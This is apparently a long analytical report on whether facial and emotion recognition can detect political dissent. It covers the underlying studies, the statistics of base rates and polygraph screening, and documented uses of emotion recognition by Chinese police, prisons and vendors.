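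Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, suggest that the model may have been measuring how people held their heads. It relied on the eyebrows, nostrils, lips and edge of the jaw, whose apparent proportions change most when a head tips forward. The model also predicted the parties of 3,401 politicians, with a correlation of 0.13, so the pattern was not limited to one laboratory. But politicians also hold their heads at different angles, so head position could still explain the result. Either way, the laboratory participants kept their faces deliberately neutral, so the model was probably not detecting what they felt at the time.

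Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023), in *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, found that clothing can also inflate a network's accuracy. They trained a network on campaign photographs of about 3,300 candidates in Danish local elections. It distinguished left-wing from right-wing candidates with 61 per cent accuracy for both men and women, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Accuracy for men had been 65 per cent until the researchers noticed that the network was using shirt collars and cropped them out. The network also tended weakly to classify happier-looking faces as right-wing (correlations of 0.17 for men and 0.15 for women).

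These studies report their results in different ways. To make them easier to compare, the last column of this table estimates how often each method would put one person on the correct side if the two sides were equally common. The estimates for the two studies by Kosinski assume that scores follow bell curves.

| Study | What the model used | Reported result | Individuals sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
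| McDuff and colleagues | Reactions to debate clips | 73.8% accuracy | 74% |
| Kosinski | Whole face in profile pictures | 72% of pairs | About 66% |
| Kosinski | Expression in profile pictures | 57% of pairs | About 55% |
| Kosinski and colleagues | Neutral face in a laboratory | Correlation of 0.22 | About 57% |
| Rasmussen and colleagues | Face in campaign photographs | 61% accuracy | 61% |

Accuracy of 66 per cent is useful for dealing with groups. A campaign that sorted a million faces this way could send its advertisements to an audience that was two-thirds sympathetic instead of half, and its mistakes would only waste some advertising. An agency that questioned people from the same list would be wrong about a third of them. In the laboratory study, guessing that everyone had average political views gave a typical error of 1 standard deviation. Using the face reduced that error only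 to 0.976, which is almost no help in judging one person.

Real crowds would also be harder to sort than Kosinski's sample, which left out the 17 per cent of dating-site users who called themselves centrists and the 26 per cent who did not know their orientation. However, Kosinski reasonably argues that several pictures per person, sharper images and purpose-built networks would probably raise the accuracy. The EU AI Act bans some systems that infer political opinions from biometric data.

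A more basic difficulty is that being liberal or conservative is different from opposing the government. When Donald Trump succeeded Barack Obama in January 2017, millions of American liberals went from supporting the president to opposing him, and millions of conservatives did the reverse, but their faces didn't change. A model of stable facial features could at best identify people who lean towards a particular ideology, many of whom might support the government.

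### Why there are no good labels for dissent

All of these studies depended on people being free to state their politics. Danish candidates run under a party's name, and dating site users have a reason to be honest about their views, since lying may match them with partners they disagree with. Where a government punishes opposition, people hide their real views (preference falsification), which makes their answers unreliable as the ground truth a developer would need.

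Police records are the obvious substitute source of labels, but Andrews and colleagues point out that a system trained on labelled examples predicts "the judgment of the labeler". They discuss a study in which Wu and Zhang trained software on fewer than 2,000 identity photographs of Chinese men and reported about 90 per cent accuracy in picking out convicted criminals. In the three example photographs Wu and Zhang published from each group, the convicted men wore dark T-shirts and looked dour, while the others wore white collars and smiled. The software could have scored well by recognising clothes or poverty, and its labels recorded whom the courts had convicted, not who had committed crimes.

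Labels for dissent would be worse, because a conviction for theft usually follows a theft that someone reported. Suppose two districts each have 10,000 residents, 500 of whom privately oppose the government. The police watch the northern district closely and arrest 200 of its opponents, but they arrest only 50 in the south. Software trained on these records would learn that northerners are four times as likely to be dissidents, and it would flag people who look or dress like northerners. The training data would label the 750 opponents who escaped arrest as loyal, so the software would learn to treat successful concealment as a sign of loyalty.

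Testing the software on arrest records that the developers had held back would not reveal any of this, since those records have the same bias. If the police then watched the north even more closely, the next year's arrests would seem to confirm the software's predictions. Informers' reports would add their own errors, because people denounce rivals and neighbours as well as dissidents.

One way social scientists measure opinions that people are afraid to admit is the list experiment. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus "I oppose the leader". If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.3, about 30 per cent of people oppose the leader. The method protects most respondents, because an answer such as three doesn't reveal which statements they agreed with. Someone in the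 second group who answers five or zero reveals their view, so researchers try to choose harmless statements such that few people will agree with all or none of them. Since most answers hide the individual's opinion, the method can't supply the labels a developer would need.

### The Hefei project

In 2022, the Hefei Comprehensive National Science Center, a Chinese research institute, announced a system that seemed to do something difficult: infer people's political opinions from their feelings. The center posted a video to mark the Communist Party's anniversary on July 1. According to Radio Free Asia's *Chinese researchers develop device they say can test loyalty*, a text summary described equipment that combined facial expressions, EEG readings and skin conductance to determine people's "concentration, recognition and mastery" of political education. In the video, a researcher sat in front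 of a screen, took a test and received a score.

Biometric Update's *China develops face biometrics, AI tool to test Party member loyalty* reports that the system gave separate scores for "learning attentiveness" and "emotional identification". The two scores fit what the party asks of its members. One member writes in the London Review of Books that members must absorb Xi Jinping's speeches both "into the brain" and "into the heart".

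Many reports called the system a loyalty test, but the quoted lines are less clear. Radio Free Asia describes it as measuring people's gratitude to the party and how far they "do as it tells them". Huang and Biometric Update use similar words for an attitude the system was supposed to strengthen. In the passage Sheremet quotes in *China has created an artificial intelligence system*, the deleted article mentions judging how well party members take in political information and collecting data to improve the lessons. Finding dull lessons requires much less of the inference chain than finding disloyal members, although officials could try to use the same scores for both.

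The post soon disappeared after a public outcry in which some commenters called the idea "high-tech brainwashing". The summary survived for a time on the Internet Archive. The institute did not answer reporters' questions, and there appears to be no published account of its methods or accuracy.

The institute said that it had urged 43 members of the research team, all of them in the party, to study party lessons while the software monitored them. Pollard's *China Taps AI to Gauge 'Loyalty' of Party Members*, which summarises a report in The Times, also says that the 43 were on the institute's own team. So the people known to have tried the system were colleagues of its developers, and they had an obvious reason to look attentive and grateful.

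If all 43 members were loyal, the trial could not have shown whether the system detects disloyalty. If three were disloyal and it flagged all three, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its hit rate would run from 29 to 100 per cent. Nobody could have known which three were disloyal unless they had confessed to colleagues.

A valid test would have needed many more people from outside the institute, including some who opposed the party and some who were merely bored by it. Participants would have had to report their opinions to researchers they trusted to keep them confidential. They should also have watched equally demanding lessons on an unpolitical subject such as accounting, because a person who concentrates on everything would otherwise seem devoted to the party. The developers would have had to fix the scoring rule in advance, try it on new people and ask some of them to fake enthusiasm.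 They should also have checked whether adding sensor data to a written quiz measured "mastery" of the material better than the quiz alone.

Even a system that measured attention accurately might mislead the party about its members' loyalty. A dissident may study a speech closely in order to argue with it, or because failing the lesson is dangerous, while a loyal member who has already heard it several times may fall asleep.

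The Chinese Communist Party still relies on more ordinary evidence. *China Communist Party tightens discipline and loyalty* (2026) describes a resolution, released on November 1, under which the party is to vet and promote officials according to their "party spirit", judged by their daily work, personal conduct, remarks, social contacts and family values. Officials can fake much of this too, but assessors can at least check a remark or a friendship with other people who know about it.

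## What error rates mean when many people are screened

Even a system that had passed a proper test would make mistakes. How far an agency could trust the system's flags would depend on its hit rate, its false positive rate, and the share of people screened who were the ones being sought (the base rate).

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, combines the three numbers:

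share of flags that are right = h × b / [h × b + f × (1 − b)]

Here h is the hit rate among the people sought, f is the false positive rate among everyone else, and b is the base rate. The numerator is the share of the population that the system flags correctly, and the denominator is the total share that it flags.

Suppose a state scans one million people to find 1,000 who are planning to attack officials, using a system with a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 10 per cent. The system flags 800 of the 1,000. It also flags 10 per cent of the other 999,000 people, which is 99,900. Of the 100,700 people flagged, only 0.8 per cent are planning an attack. A flagged person is about eight times as likely to be planning an attack as someone picked at random from the million, but if officers arrested people on the basis of the flag alone, more than 99 per cent of those arrested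 would not be planning one.

A better hit rate would hardly help. Even if the system caught all 1,000 attackers, about 1 per cent of its flags would be right. For half the flags to be right at the existing hit rate, the system could wrongly flag only 800 of the 999,000 innocent people, so its false positive rate would have to fall from 10 per cent to about 0.08 per cent.

Now suppose the state wants to find everyone who privately opposes it, and 30 per cent of the population do. With the original error rates, the system flags 240,000 opponents and 70,000 other people, so about 77 per cent of the people it flags are opponents. It also misses 60,000 opponents.

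The value of a flag therefore depends on how the state defines dissent, and an agency can't assume that the error rates for one definition apply to another. Suppose the system detects private opposition this well, and it flags all opponents, including the 1,000 attackers, at the same rate. Opponents make up 77 per cent of the people it flags, but attackers make up 800 of the 310,000, or 0.26 per cent. Police who took 77 per cent as the chance that a flagged person was dangerous would overestimate it by a factor of about 300.

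These error rates are generous. The classifier that McDuff and colleagues trained on debate viewers had a hit rate of 68 per cent and a false positive rate of 20 per cent. If a system identified a government's opponents equally well, 59 per cent of the people it flagged would be opponents if opponents made up 30 per cent of those screened, and 0.3 per cent would be if they made up 1 in 1,000.

Bayes' rule is simpler when written in odds:

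odds after a flag = odds before it × h / f

In the first example, h / f is 8, so a flag multiplies the odds by eight. If the signal is unrelated to dissent, the system flags dissidents and everyone else at the same rate, so h / f is 1 and a flag leaves the odds unchanged. A system that flagged 30 per cent of people at random would flag 300 of the 1,000 attackers and 299,700 others. It would be worthless, but an agency could make it look impressive by publicising only the 300.

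### The polygraph and the choice of threshold

No public study of emotion recognition gives reliable error rates for detecting dissidents. Researchers have studied the polygraph much more thoroughly. In 2003, the US National Research Council reviewed the evidence on using polygraphs to screen employees for spies.

A polygraph produces a score, and the agency decides how high the score must be for a person to fail. The National Academies review compared tests using an accuracy index that does not depend on this threshold. The index can be understood as the chance that a randomly chosen liar gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen truthful person, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The median was 0.86 across 52 sets of laboratory results and 0.89 across seven sets from real investigations. In studies where about 10 per cent of truthful people failed, the share of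 liars who failed ranged from 43 to 100 per cent.

The review concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident detect lying "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection". It judged that these rates overstate accuracy in real investigations, partly because procedures, examinees and circumstances vary much more there than in a laboratory. According to the review, screening is likely to be even less accurate because the examiner has no particular incident to ask about.

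The National Academies illustrated this with a hypothetical screening of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. They assumed the test had an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than they thought a polygraph could achieve in practice. The last column shows how the same test would perform on 10,000 crime suspects, half of them guilty.

| Share of spies the threshold catches | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Employees classified correctly | Failing employees who are spies | Failing suspects who are guilty |
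|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 1,598 | 84% | 0.5% | 83% |
| 50% | 5 | 340 | 97% | 1.4% | 94% |
| 20% | 2 | 39 | 99.5% | 4.9% | 98% |

The strictest threshold classifies 99.5 per cent of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies, while passing every employee would be 99.9 per cent accurate.

Improving the test would make less difference than changing whom the agency tests. With a threshold that catches half the spies, raising the accuracy index from 0.80 to 0.90 would cut false flags per spy caught to about a third, according to the National Academies' *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, an appendix to the review. Testing a group in which 1 in 1,000 people are guilty, instead of one in which half are, multiplies that ratio by about 1,000.

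No threshold is correct on scientific grounds alone, because choosing one means deciding how much each kind of error matters. If an agency thinks that missing an attacker is 100 times as bad as flagging an innocent person, it should flag anyone whose chance of being an attacker is above 1 in 101. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, a paper on forensic evidence, argues that thresholds should be high when guilt is rare, because the innocent people at risk greatly outnumber the guilty. But a state that cares very little about wrongly accusing people might consider a miss 10,000 times as bad as a false flag. It would then flag anyone whose chance of being an attacker is above about 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the base rate in the first example. Such a state could use Bayes' rule to calculate how many innocent people it would flag, but the rule can't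 show that flagging them would be irrational.

Examiners can also apply different thresholds without realising it. The National Academies describe a study in which six polygraph interpreters rated the same 30 charts on an eight-point scale of confidence in the person's guilt. If all six had used the same cut-off on the scale, one would have failed 27 per cent of the innocent people and another 76 per cent.

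The review judged the polygraph too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees, but accepted that screening might deter spies or prompt confessions because people believe the machine works. The Energy Department, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, later reduced its programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people produces fewer false positives, but each innocent person tested is still just as likely to be flagged. A flag is more likely to be correct only if spies make up a larger share of the smaller group.

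### Repeated scans

A polygraph test takes an examiner's time, but a camera at a station could scan the same commuters every day. If errors were independent from one scan to the next, a system with a false positive rate of 10 per cent would flag 65 per cent of innocent people at least once in ten scans, and more than 99 per cent in fifty. Even with a rate of 0.08 per cent, a system scanning once a day would flag about 18 per cent of innocent people at least once over 250 working days.

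An agency could turn independent errors to its advantage by acting only on repeated flags. But many causes of error persist. A man with a heavy brow still has it the next day, and someone who is afraid of the police may be afraid at every checkpoint. In the extreme case, the system flags the same people every time. These are the results of three scans of the original million people:

| How errors behave | Rule for acting | Attackers flagged | Others flagged | Flags that are right |
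|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | At least one flag | 992 | 270,729 | 0.4% |
| Independent | Three flags | 512 | 999 | 34% |
| Same people every time | Either rule | 800 | 99,900 | 0.8% |

If errors persist completely, repeat scans falsely flag the same 99,900 people and add no information, but an officer who counts flags would grow more suspicious of them. Real errors would fall between the two extremes. Where software tends to read some groups' faces as angrier, as Rhue found with Black basketball players, those groups would face more of this repeated suspicion.

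Repeated testing can also miss the people sought. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for 15 years. The National Academies considered how he would have fared on three polygraph tests in that time under a policy like the FBI's, which left less than 1 per cent of results unresolved. If 1 per cent of employees failed, a test with an accuracy index of 0.80 would catch 13 per cent of spies. If the results of his three tests were independent, Hanssen would have had a 34 per cent chance of failing at least one. At an index of 0.90, which the National Academies considered too optimistic, the chance would have been 66 per cent.

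### When a second look helps

Agencies can reply that a flag is only a reason to look more closely. This is reasonable in principle, and doctors do the same when they follow a suspicious mammogram with a biopsy. Suppose a second check, whose errors are independent of the first, also has a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 10 per cent. Of the 100,700 people flagged in the first example, it would confirm 640 attackers and 9,990 others, so 6 per cent of confirmed flags would be right. If the second check instead had a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, 42 per cent would be right.

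The second check has to be much more accurate than the first, and the agency needs enough staff to carry it out. If each case took an officer one day, the 100,700 cases would keep more than 450 officers busy for a year. Checking the people who were flagged also cannot find the 200 attackers whom the system missed. The National Academies found no established test more accurate than the polygraph that could serve as the second check, as a biopsy does after a cancer screening, so the remaining option was detailed investigation. Investigators looking for a planned attack can at least search for weapons or messages, but someone who privately opposes the government may have left no evidence of it.

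A second check by an officer who knows that the person was flagged may not be independent. In the American Polygraph Association's *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment* (2018), Krapohl and Dutton report sending the same 15 sets of polygraph charts to 102 examiners, 73 of whom returned scores. They told some examiners that every person tested had proved truthful, and the others that every one had proved deceptive. Five sets had looked clearly truthful to both the original examiner and a reviewer. Examiners who expected truthful people called these charts truthful 91 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for those who expected liars. More experienced examiners were no less biased.

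A software flag is a weaker hint than a statement that someone has proved deceptive, so it may have a smaller effect. Krapohl and Dutton also describe an experiment by Shurany, Matte and Stein in which 82 examiners scored the same truthful person's charts twice. Before the second scoring, the researchers falsely told them that a fingerprint from the crime scene closely matched the person's. The number who called the person deceptive rose from one to nine.

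Studies of people who check a computer's answers give mixed results. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), 149 members of the public compared a suspect's picture with three possible matches, all presumably innocent people. Randomly assigned high confidence scores made a face seem more like the suspect's but didn't change whom people identified. A randomly assigned criminal record did change their choices. Among participants who picked someone, 51 per cent chose the man with the record, compared with about 33 per cent expected by chance.

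People don't simply obey lie-detection software either, but it does influence them. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, participants who saw an algorithm's verdict on a statement accused its author of lying 40 per cent of the time when the verdict was "lie" and 13 per cent when it was "truth". Human checkers can also make a good system's results worse. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, gave people the answers of a face-matching system that was right every time in the test, and none of the participants matched its accuracy.

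Officers may also make the opposite mistake, releasing an attacker after correctly releasing a hundred other flagged people in a row. *You shall not pass*, a study of people checking identity photographs, found that participants made more mistakes on whichever kind of case was rarer.

Stewart and Kukucka recommend that a second reviewer not be told the first one's judgement, and that reviewers see a computer's score only after recording their own decision. An agency could also mix unflagged people into the cases it sends for review, without telling the reviewers which are which. This would work for recorded video, but an officer who stops someone in the street because of a flag already knows that the person was flagged. The stop may also frighten an innocent person, and the officer may take that fear as confirmation.

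### Errors that nobody measures

An agency that investigates only the people its system flags can't learn the system's hit rate. Suppose it investigates all 100,700 people flagged and finds the 800 attackers among them. Its files would be the same whether the system had missed 200 other attackers (a hit rate of 80 per cent) or 10,000 (7 per cent). The National Academies note that agencies do not normally investigate people further if they pass a screening polygraph.

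Among the first 2,000 employees tested in the Energy Department's programme, 85 had suspicious results, and all 85 then admitted minor security lapses, such as briefly leaving a secure computer on. These admissions were weak evidence that the test was highly accurate, though some officials took them as proof of it. The National Academies point out that if the programme was looking for serious breaches, all 85 were false positives, unless some were hiding worse offences. If it was looking for any lapse, it had probably missed a great many, because committee members repeatedly heard that almost everyone with a security clearance had committed one. To find out, examiners would have had to question the employees who passed as intensively as those who were flagged. Similarly, a state that interrogated people flagged for disloyalty could get most of them to admit to having complained about the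 government at some point, even if it had picked them at random.

Relying on confessions to confirm guilt also inflates the measured hit rate. In an example from the National Academies, 200 of 300 guilty suspects fail a polygraph, so the true hit rate is 67 per cent. Police press harder on those who fail, and 30 per cent of them confess, compared with 10 per cent of those who pass. A researcher who counted only the people who confessed, 60 who failed and 10 who passed, would report a hit rate of 86 per cent.

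The remedy is to investigate a random sample of the people the system cleared, as thoroughly as those it flagged. This is difficult when the people sought are rare. In the first example, the system clears 899,300 people, including 200 attackers, so even a sample of 10,000 would contain only about two attackers. The agency could instead send trained actors past the cameras, though an actor has less to fear than a real attacker.

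Private opposition is common enough to sample, but people may not admit to it. A list experiment would help because it hides each person's answer. An agency could run one among flagged people and another among cleared people, provided that the respondents trusted it and did not know which group they were in. With the error rates and 30 per cent base rate used above, the agency should find that about 77 per cent of the flagged group and 9 per cent of the cleared group oppose the government. If the system were no better than chance, both figures would be about 30 per cent.

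## Use by police and prisons in China

No Chinese police force or prison appears to have published a test of whether its emotion recognition software identifies the right people. Outsiders know about these systems only from company marketing, local news stories, official announcements, papers by police colleges and one anonymous engineer. An official announcement is fair evidence that an agency has a system, or at least wants to be seen as having one. A company's claim shows only what it is selling, and an academic paper may describe a system that nobody has built.

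Purchasing records would be better evidence, because they show what agencies set out to buy. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), an analysis of about 76,000 procurement notices and related documents from 2004 to May 2020, describes a "surveillance shopping spree" by officials in large cities and tiny hamlets, with uncertain results. But it covers surveillance technology in general. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), warns that Chinese agencies and their suppliers both have a motive to exaggerate what their AI can do. Some of the capabilities it describes may exist only in marketing and propaganda.

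### The market in 2021

The most detailed survey of the industry is ARTICLE 19's *Emotional Entanglement* (2021). Its researchers searched Chinese academic databases, a company directory and Chinese-language news, and examined 27 companies, ten of which offered emotion recognition for public security. The companies proposed three uses: spotting threats in a crowd, watching someone more closely after a first alert, and interrogating suspects. These five give an idea of the range:

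| Company | What it claims to analyse | Proposed uses |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha Hawkeye | "Vestibular emotional reflex", posture, speech, bodily signals | Stations, airports, borders |
| CM Cross | Heart rate and blood pressure, from video | Borders, early warning, interrogation |
| EmoKit | Face, body movements, voice, heart rate | Interrogation, bank loan interviews, mental health care |
| Taigusys | "Light vibrations" on the face and body | Prisons, interrogation, hospitals |
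| Xinktech | Face, posture, words, bodily signals | Interrogation, customs inspections |

All of these claims come from vendors. Alpha Hawkeye relies on the same reflex that Minkin proposed for VibraImage, and nobody appears to have shown independently that the reflex reveals hostile intentions.

A few claims include results. According to a local news story cited by ARTICLE 19, the authorities at Yiwu railway station in eastern China used Alpha Hawkeye's system to catch 153 "criminals" in the year to October 2015. The story's headline was about people carrying two different identity cards. Officers could confirm that offence without reading anyone's emotions, as with the contraband at the Sochi Olympics. The figure also leaves out people who were stopped but had committed no offence. Alpha Hawkeye ran trials at stations and airports in several other cities, but did not make clear whether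 these used emotion recognition or only facial recognition.

Police forces have helped some companies to train their software. Interrogation software from Miaodong, a start-up in the southern province of Guizhou, was reputedly right only half the time until police in the city of Liupanshui gave the company archived videos of interrogations. The company says accuracy then rose to 80 per cent. If the officers' opinions of who was lying counted as the right answers, the software had only learned to reproduce those opinions. Xinktech worked with police officers to label more than 2,000 hours of video, so its labels also came from people whose work makes them habitually suspicious.

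Police colleges have supplied much of the reasoning that companies repeat in their advertising. A paper from the Hubei Police Academy proposes filming criminals before and after their crimes, then training software to find the same facial movements in people with no criminal record. The proposal depends on the assumption that people feel guilty before they commit a crime and can't hide it from a camera with high enough resolution.

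Two researchers at Sichuan Police College applied the same reasoning to politics, proposing a system for inspecting travellers at the Tibetan border that they believed could identify "Tibetan independence elements". But someone who believes in Tibetan independence has no obvious reason to feel guilty about it. The researchers also gave a more benign reason for the system, that travellers resent long inspections and feel discriminated against, and software would send fewer of them for a second check.

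### The engineer's account from Xinjiang

In May 2021, the BBC programme Panorama reported a software engineer's account of installing emotion-detection cameras in police stations in Xinjiang. The region, in north-western China, is home to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority whom the state has detained in large numbers. The New Arab's *Chinese authorities testing 'emotion-recognition' technology on Muslim Uighurs* (2021) quotes him as saying that the camera stood three metres from the subject and was "similar to a lie detector but far more advanced". *‘Emotion tracking’ AI tested on Uyghur Muslims*, in the trade publication Inavate, adds that the software analysed tiny changes in a person's expression and skin pores and displayed their supposed state of mind as a coloured pie chart. The engineer said the purpose was "pre-judgement", in which police form a view of someone before they have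 credible evidence.

This account comes from one man, who feared for his safety and did not give his name or his employer's. He showed the BBC photographs of five Uyghurs on whom he said the government had tested the system. The photographs might confirm that these people existed and had sat in front of a camera, but not what results the software gave or what the police did next. In the reply quoted in The Independent's *China tests AI ‘emotion-detection’ software on Uighur Muslims*, the Chinese embassy in London says that people in China live in harmony "regardless of their ethnic backgrounds", but neither confirms nor denies that the cameras exist.

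Reports about two companies that ARTICLE 19 had surveyed a few months earlier make the account more plausible. Xinktech's chief executive had told a conference about results from using its products in Xinjiang, and the company reportedly sold its interrogation platform to police and prosecutors there. Alpha Hawkeye had run a trial in Urumqi, the regional capital. These reports suggest that emotion recognition had reached Xinjiang's security agencies, but they come largely from companies promoting their products, and nothing connects either company to the engineer. It is unknown how many police stations had the cameras or whether anyone was detained because of the system's output.

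Even if every detail is accurate, the setting makes the Othello error likely, because a Uyghur facing a camera in a Xinjiang police station has good reason to be frightened, whatever they have done or believe.

### Prisons and drug rehabilitation centres

Prison authorities have been more open about such systems than the police in Xinjiang have. State media reported in August 2023 that China had more than 100 "smart prisons", which use networks of cameras and sensors to track inmates. Ryan and colleagues report that Panyu Prison in Guangzhou introduced a facial recognition roll-call that also flagged prisoners who seemed angry, so a prison psychologist could intervene. Researchers at Zhejiang Police College and at a prison in Jilin have published papers on similar technology.

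The value of the roll-call depends on what the prison does after an alert. If a prison of 3,000 people held two roll-calls a day and the software wrongly classified 1 per cent of calm faces as angry, it would produce about 60 false alarms daily. A short conversation with a psychologist does little harm to a prisoner who was squinting, and may help one who is in distress. But an alert could do lasting damage if it went into a file that affected the prisoner's treatment. Ryan and colleagues worry that prisons may punish people for the emotions they show, regardless of what they do. They cite no case in which Panyu Prison did so.

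Taigusys makes a similar offer to prisons. At a Beijing police exhibition in 2019, its representatives said its system could prevent self-harm and violence by notifying staff when inmates showed "abnormal emotions". Its software also scores qualities such as "physical and mental balance". The Taipei Times (2021) reports that the company had installed its systems in prisons, police checkpoints, schools and care homes. Chen, who spoke for the company, claimed that technology could have prevented a 2020 attack in the southern region of Guangxi, in which a security guard stabbed 41 people, although the company's system had no opportunity to detect that attack.

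A newer approach uses large language models to look for signs of emotional trouble in a person's records. A compulsory drug rehabilitation centre in Wuhan has announced that it uses DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to combine files, records of conversations and behavioural data. The platform is supposed to analyse residents' psychological state in real time and warn staff of "abnormal emotional fluctuations" in people they are watching closely. The centre says it does this to tailor each person's rehabilitation.

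The centre's announcement, as Ryan and colleagues quote it, does not mention faces, voices or heart rates, so the system may be analysing what residents said and did. That would be closer to text sentiment analysis than to emotion recognition. Residents who know that staff feed their conversations into a warning system have a reason to say less.

Ryan and colleagues also describe a prison product that scores inmates for "degree of danger" and "degree of viciousness" based on their records and a personality assessment. The product does not need emotion recognition, but a prison could use the kind of file it provides to record that an emotion recognition system had rated an inmate as angry at roll-call.

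### The police exhibitions of 2026

In June 2026, companies showed newer equipment at an international police and anti-terrorism exhibition in Beijing. Zhang describes a camera from the video surveillance company Tiandy that measures the heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen and blood flow of up to six people at once. They stand in front of it for about ten seconds, and a screen shows their readings beside their live images, with abnormal readings in yellow or red. Tiandy recommends four cameras for the area where people wait for interrogation, to cover two dozen people.

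Tiandy told visitors that the vital-sign readings were more than 90 per cent accurate. That figure does not cover emotions or intentions, and it depends on how close a reading must be to count as accurate. If one reading in ten were wrong, measuring four vital signs in 24 people would produce about ten wrong readings each time. A fast pulse would also be normal in people waiting for a police interrogation.

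Tiandy said that the system could warn of a sudden medical crisis, track where detainees were and flag police misconduct, such as leaving a detainee alone or sending a single officer to conduct an interrogation. These aims are worthwhile where detainees may fall ill or suffer abuse, and none of them requires knowing why a pulse is fast. On this description, the camera is a health monitor. It would become a tool for emotion recognition only if officers treated a pulse reading shown in red as a sign of fear or guilt.

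Zhang reports that another exhibitor, Lianxin, offers a camera for assessing personality and the risk of criminal behaviour, which is supposedly in use at more than 30 police stations. Exhibitors in general said their equipment would save labour at a time when police forces are short of frontline officers.

Lie detection was also on show at an exhibition in the eastern city of Lianyungang in September. *How to catch a baddie* (Tay, 2026) describes a dog-shaped patrol robot trained for more than 200 situations, including "suspicious or hostile behaviour". It fires a net at anyone who raises a knife in front of it. Recognising a raised knife is much easier than recognising hostility, because observers can check whether the person really had a knife.

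The exhibitions also suggest that the industry has become more interested in selling abroad. In 2021, ARTICLE 19 found no sign that the companies it examined had immediate plans to export emotion recognition, but the Beijing exhibition was aimed at foreign as well as Chinese police forces. Indonesian officials expressed interest in Chinese equipment, particularly for counterterrorism.

### Which systems are meant to find dissent

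Most of these systems have stated purposes other than finding political opponents:

| System | Kind of evidence | Stated purpose | Aimed at dissent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan border inspection | Academic paper | Find independence supporters, shorten inspections | Yes, but only a proposal |
| Cameras in Xinjiang police stations | One anonymous witness | "Pre-judgement" | Unclear |
| Alpha Hawkeye at Yiwu station | Local news story | Catch criminals | No |
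| Xinktech and EmoKit interrogation systems | Vendor claims | Question suspects | Not specifically |
| Panyu Prison roll-call | ASPI's account of published sources | Alert a psychologist to anger | No |
| Taigusys in prisons | Vendor claim | Prevent violence and self-harm | No |
| Wuhan drug rehabilitation centre | Official statement | Tailor rehabilitation | No |
| Tiandy camera | Vendor claim | Detect medical crises and police misconduct | No |

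The Hefei project for party members also belongs among the unclear cases.

An agency can use a system for purposes other than the stated one. Police in China interrogate dissidents as well as thieves, and an interrogation product works the same way on both. In Xinjiang, the state treats ordinary religious and cultural behaviour as a security matter, so it is hard to distinguish looking for crime from looking for disloyalty. Still, the only explicit plan to use emotion recognition against political opponents is an academic proposal, and there appears to be no public evidence that anyone built the proposed system.

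Chinese authorities also have better ways than emotion recognition to find people who have acted on their opposition. In 2022, crowds protested against strict Covid-19 lockdowns by holding up blank sheets of paper. Ryan and colleagues report that police identified protesters by combining facial recognition, phone tracking and databases, then visited them at home, including some who had covered their faces. Police could find these people by establishing where they had been, without knowing anything about their emotions.

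At least one company has tried to predict political opposition before people express it, using methods other than emotion recognition. Leaked documents show that Geedge Networks has been developing tools to predict who might criticise the Communist Party, according to the Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 10*. The tools use people's social media, location, telecommunications and online activity. The foundation found no evidence that Geedge had finished or deployed them. *China Aims A.I. at Predicting Who Could Pose a Political Risk* (Barnes, 2026) reports on research into the company's struggle to develop the technology under American restrictions. These records also have weaknesses, but a message criticising the party is more directly related to political dissent than a detected emotion is.

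### How an emotion score could enter a risk file

An emotion score would matter more if it became part of a permanent record. Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform shows how that could happen. The platform combines information about residents from many sources and alerts the police to people it classes as suspicious. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) describes a phone app through which the platform sends officers to investigate people and the officers report what they learn.

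The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice describes alerts triggered when someone has too many children, keeps an unusual amount of fuel in a vehicle, or uses a virtual private network (VPN), which hides internet activity. The police receive these alerts directly and use them as grounds for detention, although none of these triggers establishes that someone is dangerous. In *Turning ghosts into humans*, Clarke (2021) calls the wider practice "social sorting", in which a state identifies people and ranks them to put them in their place.

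Suppose, for illustration, that such a platform gives 3 points for using a VPN, 1 for extra fuel and 1 for seeming agitated at a police station, and sends an alert at 5. A farmer who has a VPN and a spare can of diesel has 4 points. He goes to the police station to renew a document and waits two hours beside a man in handcuffs. A camera labels him "anxious", which raises his score to 5 and triggers an alert, and officers go to his house. His file records his anxiety but doesn't mention the wait or the man in handcuffs.

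Errors are hard to correct when officers must act on them. Ryan and colleagues report that early versions of the platform misidentified some people or wrongly classed them as high-risk, but that the police had orders to follow it without question.

There appears to be no public evidence that emotion scores have been added to the platform. The closest documented plans come from elsewhere. In 2017, Alpha Hawkeye planned to build a "high-risk crowd database" and match its footage against national facial recognition databases. Researchers at a highway institute in Xi'an proposed recording the facial expressions of drivers who avoided tolls and sharing a "highway traveller credit database" with the Ministry of Public Security. ARTICLE 19 found no sign that anyone had tested the toll system.

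Adding emotion labels to police data is technically easy, because a label attached to an identified face is just another entry in a table. By late 2019, the police data system in Zhejiang province contained more than 600 categories of data, according to the Oxford institute. Adding emotion recognition to existing cameras may also cost little, an ARTICLE 19 researcher said in another Taipei Times report (2021).

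### Why an agency might keep a tool that does not work

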